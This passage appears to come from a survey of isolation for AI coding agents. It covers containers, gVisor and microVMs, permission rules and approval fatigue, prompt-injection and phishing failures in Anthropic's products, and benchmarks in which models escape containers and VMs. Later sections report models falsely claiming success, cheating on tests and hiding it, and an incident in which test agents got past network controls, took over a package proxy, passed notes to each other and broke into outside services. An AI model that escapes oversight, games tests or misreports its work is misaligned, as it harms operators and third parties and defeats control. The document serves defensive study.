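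Small configuration changes had large effects. When Lin and colleagues added just the network management capability, which some containers legitimately need, the number of successful privilege attacks rose from 4 to 11. That supports Kamp and Watson's doubts about dividing root's powers. Some defenses also depended on each other. For example, hiding the host's password file didn't help if root in the container had every capability. In other cases, AppArmor and seccomp both blocked the same step of an attack, so the attack worked only if both allowed it.

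All 11 exploits took on root's identity by calling the same kernel function. Lin and colleagues restricted that call and stopped all of them with negligible slowdown. However, this defense targeted attacks they had already studied, and an attacker who controls the kernel may have other options.

These results describe Docker 17.09 and exploits published in 2016 and 2017. The sample also included no attacks on runc or badly configured containers, so it can't show how common those are. A 2025 survey that Marchand and colleagues cite catalogs more than 200 weaknesses in container systems, but it gives no success rate. Marchand and colleagues installed the flaws used in their own tests, so their results measure a model's ability to exploit a weak container, not how often containers are weak.

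### gVisor and virtual machines

The alternatives to an ordinary container put something else between the program and the host's kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, imitates much of the Linux kernel in an ordinary process. It intercepts a program's system calls and carries out many of them itself. When it needs the host, it uses a smaller set of calls behind a seccomp filter. Because gVisor acts on its own copy of a call's arguments, it avoids the race that Watson exploited. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that it can still reach. In exchange, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't work because gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature.

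A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and software called the hypervisor uses features of the processor to keep that kernel out of the host's memory. A program that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but it needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the software around it, to reach the host.

A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including disks, network cards and other devices. The code that imitates them can have flaws too, and a complete operating system takes time to start and uses memory. A microVM leaves out most of the devices. Amazon wrote Firecracker to run many customers' short programs on shared machines, and it can start a microVM in a fraction of a second. Kata Containers puts containers inside small virtual machines, so developers can keep their usual images and tools. Each virtual machine still needs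 memory for its own kernel, and sharing files or a graphics processor with the host takes more work than it does with an ordinary container.

According to MITRE's *MID-015*, advice for designers of embedded devices, containers are generally weaker than virtual machines because a kernel usually offers attackers more to target than a hypervisor does. But a virtual machine also uses other parts of the host. Hansen Partnership measured how much host kernel code ran under different kinds of sandbox. In every test, Nabla, which runs a program as a tightly filtered process, used less of it than containers inside virtual machines did. Hypervisors were harder to measure because their supporting programs also use the kernel. The amount of code is only a rough guide to the number of flaws, but the results show that a well-filtered process can compete with a virtual machine.

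A virtual machine also doesn't control what a program sends over the network. Red Hat tested this in July 2026 with three copies of a coding agent's environment. One ran in a Kata virtual machine. Another used OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA that limits files with Landlock and sends network traffic through an egress proxy, a service that all permitted outbound traffic must pass through. The third had both. Red Hat then ran two attacks in each:

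| Protection | Sending secrets to an outside server | Exploiting CVE-2026-31431 |
|---|---|---|
| Kata only | Succeeded | Blocked |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Red Hat ran the first attack directly instead of through the agent, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would refuse. Red Hat tried only two attacks, and it sells the virtual machine product it tested, but the results match what each barrier controls.

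### How much isolation is enough

Official and commercial advice mostly depends on how far the operator trusts the program. In *Container security*, Microsoft does not consider a shared kernel "a sufficient security boundary for hostile multi-tenant workloads", meaning programs from customers who may attack each other. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) discusses the payment card industry's guidance, which recommends considering hypervisors or dedicated sandboxes for high-risk programs.

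The UK government took a similar approach to shared cloud services. Its *Cloud Security Guidance Separation*, published in 2014 and since withdrawn, said that customers who were well known and low risk might need little assurance that the service kept them apart, but that untrusted or very sensitive data could require more.

The country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice specifically for agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says agents should always run in sandboxes, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC's scale for separating an agent from other programs runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware, so a virtual machine on a shared computer falls short of the top level, although its hypervisor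 provides a stronger boundary than an ordinary container.

The NCSC also warns that an agent may find and exploit mistakes in the configuration or flaws in the controls. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that they still work. For particularly risky work, it considers the most robust option to be a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information already downloaded.

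An agent with a shell is hard to classify as trusted or untrusted. Its operator chose it and wants it to succeed, but it runs code that nobody has reviewed and may follow instructions hidden in what it reads. Marchand and colleagues observed that the largest companies hosting AI models typically use microVMs or gVisor. Many open-source agents and tools on developers' own computers use ordinary Docker containers because these containers are faster and more compatible.

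## Command filters and sandboxes in coding agents

Many developers run coding agents directly on their own computers. Three of the main ones, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent built into the code editor Cursor, each have two kinds of control. Permission rules determine whether a command may start and whether someone must approve it first, and a sandbox restricts the command while it runs. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) found that the two interact in complicated ways. The protections also differ between operating systems, and sometimes between the desktop and command-line versions of the same product.

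### Command lists

Claude Code checks a command against rules that deny it, then rules that ask the user about it, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match. Codex rules match the beginning of a command. OpenAI (2026) uses them on its own engineers' machines to allow common harmless commands, such as ones that only display proposed code changes, and to block or ask about particular dangerous ones.

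Like `rbash`, these rules check the text of a command. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists that people had written for agents and found that 69.0% to 98.6% missed some of what they were meant to block, depending on the kind of bypass.

Allow rules tend to fail because people write them too broadly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any use of a language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can start any other program. Administrators made the same mistake in the 1980s when they approved editors that had shell escapes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that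 even at OpenAI, a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

Claude Code now ignores the broadest allow rules when a classifier is reviewing commands, but it needs a list to identify those rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

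An incomplete list does less harm if an unrecognized command stays confined. Claude Code users can list commands that should run outside the sandbox, and the harness compares this list with the text of each command. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a script starts a listed program, the command's text doesn't match, so both the script and the program stay in the sandbox. This may inconvenience the user, but it doesn't give the agent any extra access.

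### Approval fatigue

Commands that match no rule usually go to the user for approval. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

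Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic later tested this by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, participants saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

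The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. But testers who didn't care would probably have done equally badly throughout, so the decline is better evidence of fatigue than the overall rate is. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts by August but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They seem able to reject requests that are rare and substantial enough to read.

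Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off protection. Trębacz and colleagues observed that frustrated Codex users switched to a mode with no sandbox. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

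Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model decide, in the user's place, whether to allow an agent's actions. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the output of tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

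The classifier did slightly worse on an earlier set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to tidy up some proposed code changes, for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic considered the classifier better than no checks but possibly worse than careful review of every action. The classifier became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

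OpenAI's reviewer model checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In a sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Trębacz and colleagues reported that testers had misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have refused. They also noted that it does not check harmful actions the agent takes inside the sandbox, and they don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

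### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions anyone has to make, because a command that can't do much damage doesn't need approval. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of a more detailed command allowlist for much the same reason.

On macOS, all three agents use Seatbelt, which confines a process to the operations listed in a profile. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which starts a command in its own namespaces. Bubblewrap doesn't need a container image because it can give the command access to selected parts of the host's file system and make some of them read-only. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described an earlier version of Codex that limited file access with Landlock and blocked the network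 with seccomp. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the Linux defaults. The kernel enforces the limits set by each of these tools, so they hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer but can write only to the project and a temporary directory. On Linux, the sandbox's network namespace has no outside connection, so outbound traffic has to go through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination's name against an allowlist, which starts empty. Codex also limits writing to the project and temporary directories, and it turns network access off.

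A project directory that a coding agent can write to carries the same risk as a writable directory shared with a container. A command could, for example, edit the agent's settings to give it more access in the next session. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to those settings, shell startup files and Git hooks (programs that Git runs automatically), even in directories where the agent can otherwise write. Codex makes its own settings directory and Git's directory read-only. Administrators of System III's restricted shell had to protect `.profile` for the same reason.

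Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If the user turns it on but it can't start because a component is missing, the harness runs commands without it unless a setting prevents this. These defaults are the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, as does Cursor's desktop editor on macOS. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and commands that the user has set to run automatically have the user's full access.

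Stored credentials are another gap, because a sandboxed command can read them unless the user lists them as off limits. A newer option gives the command a placeholder instead of the real credential. When the command sends a request to an approved server, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the credential. This lets the command use the credential without learning it, much as OpenSSH's unprivileged process can request a signature without seeing the secret key. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts work.

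For unattended work, Anthropic advises running the whole harness, not just its shell commands, inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the same sandbox. It considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest option.

### What failed in Anthropic's products

Willison (2026) complained in a blog post, *How we contain Claude across products*, that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic's account as an exception. The account covers three products with different barriers. For the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses permission rules and the operating-system sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and shares only the folders the user selects.

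Anthropic chose a stronger barrier for Cowork because its typical user can't judge a shell command. Developers can read what Claude Code proposes to run, though judging by the approval figures, many probably don't.

The first failure was that Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. These settings can include a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. If a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it and opened it in Claude Code, a hook could run before the trust question appeared, so the project's author could run a command with the developer's permissions. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user accepted the project before reading or running its configuration.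 Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the Internet, even though it is already on the user's disk.

A project's author shouldn't control the sandbox just because the user has accepted the project. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could let the agent leave the sandbox even after the user had blocked it from doing so. The user's choice now takes precedence. Project settings also can't turn off the limits on files.

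An internal security exercise exposed another failure in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

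That result is for one prompt, so it isn't a general rate for phishing. Checks based on the user's intentions couldn't help, because they look for actions that conflict with what the user asked for, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic thought a human contractor would have done the same. The remedy was to keep the credentials where the agent couldn't read them and to block the outgoing request, whoever had asked for it. After the exercise, the researchers shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, and someone noticed that some of Anthropic's own agents read those messages. They added a marker to the discussion so they could tell if an agent picked it up.

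The third failure involved Anthropic's own API, which was on Cowork's allowlist because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Following those instructions, Claude would read the user's other files and upload them to that account. The egress proxy let the upload through because the address was approved.

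The proxy checked where a request was going but not whose authority it used. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with files. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token, so it rejects a key supplied by an attacker. Anthropic had to put the check there because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

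Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant". Approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there, including ones the administrator never considered. For example, an administrator might approve a code-sharing site so that an agent can download libraries, but the site also accepts uploads. Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Limiting the agent to downloads would require either a proxy that parses the requests or a separate service that only offers downloads.

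Virtual machines also made Cowork harder to supervise. Companies often run security software that watches for suspicious programs on employees' computers, but this software can't inspect what runs inside a virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Hardened parts and home-made parts

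Anthropic also concluded that the parts it had built itself were the weakest. The hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor all held, while its own allowlist proxy failed. It attributed the difference to the attention attackers had already given the established parts. The code that read project settings early fits the same pattern, since Anthropic had written that too.

The evidence is a handful of incidents at one company, and it shows only that nobody reported a break in the established parts of these products. Runc and the Linux kernel had long been in wide use when researchers found the container escapes of 2024 to 2026. The conclusion is also of limited use, because standard parts can't supply everything an agent needs. A hypervisor can keep Cowork out of the rest of the computer, but it can't determine which Anthropic account belongs to the user, so someone has to write new code to do that.

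Anthropic recommends using established tools where possible and being wary of custom ones. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on the custom parts, as Anthropic did before releasing code execution on claude.ai. Plaskett found that agents with similar designs often had similar vulnerabilities, so outside researchers may find the same flaw in several products.

### Sandboxes that someone can waive

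Some commands, such as docker, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user decides, a classifier decides, or the command runs without any check. An existing allow rule for the command also approves the second attempt, so a rule that someone wrote to avoid prompts can also let the command run outside the sandbox.

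Codex has a similar procedure, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* says it is often better to allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox than to broadly expand the agent's access. All the agents that Plaskett reviewed had some way to grant exceptions.

A command running inside any of these sandboxes can't remove the kernel's limits. But the harness, which runs outside, decides whether to apply those limits to each new command. This makes the sandbox only as reliable as the approval process it was supposed to replace, because a tired user or a mistaken classifier may grant an exception to an agent that can't break out. Prompt injection could lead the agent to ask for one.

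Trębacz and colleagues noted that an agent trained to complete tasks has an incentive to treat an approval request as an obstacle. For this reason, Codex stops after repeated refusals. Claude Code returns the decision to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

The first version of Cowork had no such exceptions. The entire agent, including its harness, ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside was allowed to run commands on the host for the agent. An attacker who had persuaded Claude would still have had to break out of the virtual machine.

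Under this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all, even to help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the add-on programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine. Anthropic said that moving the harness had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. That is reasonable for the code, but the add-on programs now run like any other software the user has installed.

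A sandbox can rule out exceptions without a virtual machine. In Claude Code's strict mode, the harness ignores requests to run a blocked command outside the sandbox. Commands the user has already exempted still run outside it, so the exemption list has to be short. If an administrator imposes strict mode, the harness also ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox.

Administrators can block Codex's no-sandbox mode, as OpenAI does for its own staff. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes another option, in which an administrator lists the allowed sets of access rules and Codex refuses all others, including any added in future versions. Exceptions for single commands remain possible under either restriction, and on OpenAI's own machines the reviewer model can approve them.

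If an agent can't get exceptions, people have to decide in advance what it will need, and a task stops if they leave something out. They may also allow too much. Cowork's upload to the attacker's account didn't require an exception because the allowlist already permitted it.

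## Tests of language models inside containers and virtual machines

In 2026, several groups told language models to break out of the kinds of containers and virtual machines that confine coding agents. These tests measure whether a model can escape. Measuring how often a model tries to escape without being asked requires a different kind of test. The ability to escape matters even for an agent that would not try unasked, because an attacker can use prompt injection to tell it to.

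### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. In each of its 18 scenarios, the researchers put a model in a container with a deliberate weakness and ask it to find a line of text stored on the host. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact text.

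The host in these scenarios is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes from the container reaches only that virtual machine. The model gets a shell, network access and, in most scenarios, root inside the container. The prompt states that the model is in a container and may do whatever the challenge requires, but doesn't identify the weakness.

Four scenarios involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight involve container settings, such as privileged mode and access to Docker's socket, or container tools, such as the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. Six involve the kernel. The researchers wrote a working solution for each scenario to make sure it was solvable.

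A security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently. No two experts differed by more than two points on any scenario.

| Level | Scenarios | Expert's estimated time | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Obvious configuration mistake |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Mistake with a well-known method of attack |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Specific flaw, or an attack with several steps |
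| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Complex flaw that takes research |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Kernel flaw or sophisticated flaw in container software |

The times overlap because the scale also reflects how much knowledge an attack takes.

### The first results

Nine models each made five attempts at every scenario. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Each of these two leading models succeeded in 40% of its attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. These figures imply that the two succeeded nearly every time at levels 1 and 2.

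Many attempts cost only about $1. Each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, but individual scenarios followed this pattern less closely. Some took a minimum amount of work before any attempt succeeded. Models solved others in attempts of very different lengths, which makes repeated short attempts worthwhile. A few failed low-budget attempts are therefore weak evidence that a container is safe.

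Marchand and colleagues also tried telling the two leading models which weakness was present. With small budgets, both did much better, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

Models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Two relied on the virtual machine's default login credentials, and the other two exploited a kernel flaw other than the one under test. The researchers closed all four. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes such a discovery as a sign that gaps appear easily even when a security-conscious team designs the container.

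### How models behaved when they failed

Some models kept working until they ran out of tokens, while others stopped early or submitted text they had made up.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Failures in which the model stopped early | Failures in which it falsely claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
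| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80% | 67% |

DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failures, while GPT-5 made no false claims. DeepSeek-R1 also submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt, and 94 in one case. A language model classified whether each model stopped and whether it made false claims, using one transcript per scenario, so these percentages are based on at most 18 attempts for each model.

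GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they also attribute many of its failures to refusals. It refused four of the 18 scenarios at the start and objected at some point in nearly half of its attempts, often by asking for proof of authorization. Its score therefore reflects its refusals as well as its ability, and a different prompt might have raised the score.

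### Newer models and the limits of the benchmark

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so the extra tokens may explain part of the improvement.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, each time after breaking its own sandbox while trying to escape. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its sandbox in 20 of its 31 failures, and GPT-5.5 did so in 15 of its 32. Some of these crashes took down the whole virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

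All of the weaknesses were already public, so the scores don't show how well a model can find new ones. Nobody was monitoring the models, so the tests didn't require stealth. But the harness was simple, with no web search or long-term memory, and a better-equipped agent might score higher. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

### A virtual machine that shared too much

SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test hypervisors, but other groups tested virtual machines during the summer. On 23 July, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that Claude Cowork could leave its virtual machine on a Mac after they sent it one short message. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, the virtual machine could write to the Mac's file system, although only root inside it was supposed to have that access. The agent became root through a flaw in the guest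 kernel and could then reach anything the logged-in user could. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users had been at risk.

The barrier between the agent and most of the user's files was inside the guest, where a kernel flaw could remove it. The hypervisor didn't fail. A safer design would have the host share only the folders the user selected, so that root access in the guest wouldn't expose any others. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* wrongly calls the flaw a zero-day, since Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June. Techzine reported that Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, but the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default.

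### Trail of Bits and GPT-5.6-Cyber

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 26 August 2026) describes a more direct test of the hypervisor. An engineer at the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a virtual machine on his Linux computer and read a file. The virtual machine used KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor, and QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's devices. The engineer strengthened the setup after each round and later tried a Firecracker microVM.

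| Setup | Flaws the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel missing recent updates | One that developers had disclosed weeks earlier | Host crashed after about an hour |
| Kernel updated, other software from Debian | Two known flaws whose fixes hadn't reached Debian's package | Escape |
| Latest QEMU and network library, with few features | Three zero-days and one known flaw | Escape in a run of about 12 hours |
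| Firecracker | Known flaws in the host kernel | Host crashed, no escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the host before the agent got out. The engineer had no doubt that the attempt would have worked with more revision. The third round is the most important because it shows that installing every available update wasn't enough to prevent an escape. The agent abandoned approaches that failed and combined several flaws, working for hours with little guidance while the engineer mainly restarted the computer when it froze.

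Some defenses helped. AppArmor blocked an attack on a printing service, and the agent could not exploit another flaw because the engineer had turned off the virtual machine's display. The agent did not escape from Firecracker, although the engineer thought it might have with more time.

The test covered only one computer, which ran an older version of Debian with the kernel's protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent tried to exploit such a flaw but couldn't do so reliably, so this setting probably didn't decide the result. The agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so that it could keep working if the virtual machine crashed. This meant it could have cheated, and the engineer relied on checking its finished attack to catch that.

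Limiting access to specialist security models would not necessarily remove this ability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting serious flaws. OpenAI thinks the specialist model lost points for writing shorter reports.

### How well Firecracker held

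Firecracker's result is consistent with *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which examined five products that isolate AI-generated code. The paper found clear architectural differences between microVMs, imitation kernels such as gVisor, and containers, but not between products of the same type.

Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' agents in Firecracker microVMs. Its chief technology officer had an openly available model without safeguards try to escape. The model studied the guest kernel, built its own virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a program to search for flaws, but it failed to escape. Vercel (2026) then offered outside researchers up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, for breaking its sandbox between 18 August and 1 September. Escaping from the container inside the microVM didn't count, because Vercel doesn't treat that container as a security boundary.

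Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports that researchers at the security company pwn.ai, using an automated research harness, found a flaw within three days and eventually developed it into a full escape from guest to host on their own machines. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the finding on 3 October and called it a KVM zero-day, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Yibelo's later account places the flaw in the host kernel's networking code instead. A flaw there explains why a small hypervisor wasn't enough, since the host kernel still has to handle the guest's network traffic.

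Vercel paid the maximum of $50,000. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, cautioned that the size of the payment doesn't prove that anyone reached real customers' data. The result is weaker evidence about language models than the Trail of Bits test, because people at pwn.ai worked alongside the harness. But it does show that Firecracker's earlier success against two models didn't guarantee it would withstand later attacks.

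In October, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how Vercel's network filter handled certificates, the digital documents that identify servers. It didn't involve Vercel's virtual machines. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could use the flaw to send data to a destination outside the allowlist.

### Tendency to break the rules

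In these tests, people had either told the models to escape or were looking for an escape themselves. Evidence about whether models tend to attempt escapes without being told to has to come from models working on other tasks, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026.

AISI has measured a broader tendency, which it calls cheating, to take prohibited or out-of-scope actions to achieve a task's goal. Every model AISI tested cheated in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often didn't admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

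These cheating rates include actions that never touch the sandbox, so they aren't escape rates. A model working on an attack exercise may also behave differently from one fixing a customer's code. But Mythos Preview, which had the highest recorded score on SandboxEscapeBench, broke the rules in roughly one run in thirteen. An operator who runs such an agent thousands of times can't assume it will never probe its sandbox.

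In one AISI exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to attack systems on a test network. OpenAI reported that the model reused a credential that another lab's agent had left public, tried to get around request limits and registered accounts with outside network services. The model also made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet as part of a failed attack on the test network. AISI considered these actions unsanctioned, although the model was still trying to complete the exercise.

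## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of two models involved in an escape that nobody had asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around the limits on their network access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents later took control of a computer cluster at OpenAI. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the other model, a research prototype that it never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

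The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

### One exit for many containers

Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. OpenAI controlled the network separately, and most containers had no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy. A package proxy downloads software packages from public sites, stores copies and sends them to machines that request them. For some tasks, OpenAI also provided WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central rules.

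This is a common arrangement, and it is safer than letting every container contact public sites. But Artifactory had internet access that the agents lacked, so any agent that could misdirect it would gain that access, which made it a potential confused deputy. Many runs also logged in to it with the same credential, and it wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. OpenAI had separated the containers from each other and then connected them all to one service that could store what they wrote. This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism.

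### Notes in the proxy

The incident began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent couldn't reach the Google Drive files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

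The agents didn't need a software flaw to leave these notes, because the shared credential already let them write where others could read. The missing safeguard was a separate view of Artifactory for each run. The notes worked like the simplest leaks on Lampson's list.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to internet addresses they chose. They had learned part of the method from the notes. A firewall that let Artifactory reach only the package sites it needed would have limited the damage despite the flaw.

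WebCache failed in a different way on the same day, when agents used it to change things on outside sites although it was meant for fetching content. They created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small web proxy there, using six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Restricting WebCache to reading would have prevented these changes.

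On 26 June, agents became administrators of Artifactory, the service that was supposed to limit them. They sent a forged token to a little-used function for renewing access tokens, which returned a valid one with administrator rights. The agents then created accounts for themselves and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. OpenAI could have blocked the renewal function, since agents didn't need it to install packages.

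### The July rebuild

The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorized accounts and plug-ins and took the server offline. They brought up a new copy on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Starting with a new copy also unintentionally erased the notes. Testing resumed on 7 July.

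Agents reached a public website through the new Artifactory at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online. Later that day they were leaving messages again, this time in the names of directories they could create without logging in. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, much as the maintainer of rssh had filtered out the dangerous options he knew about. But Artifactory still had internet access and a shared place for agents to write.

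On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and became root in the virtual machine around it. A second agent did the same and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent got around them by going through Artifactory.

Agents also got Artifactory to store their own container image under a trusted image's name. Artifactory had interpreted the same request one way when choosing where to fetch the image and another way when choosing where to store it, a mismatch similar to the one behind sudo's 2021 overflow. Any container that later requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The usual remedy is to check an image's contents against a known fingerprint instead of trusting its name.

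### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. They first needed a more convenient base than Artifactory, and found one on 9 July at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer was running an application that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. Agents exploited it and became root inside the customer's container. They also used a leaked credential to store files in an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

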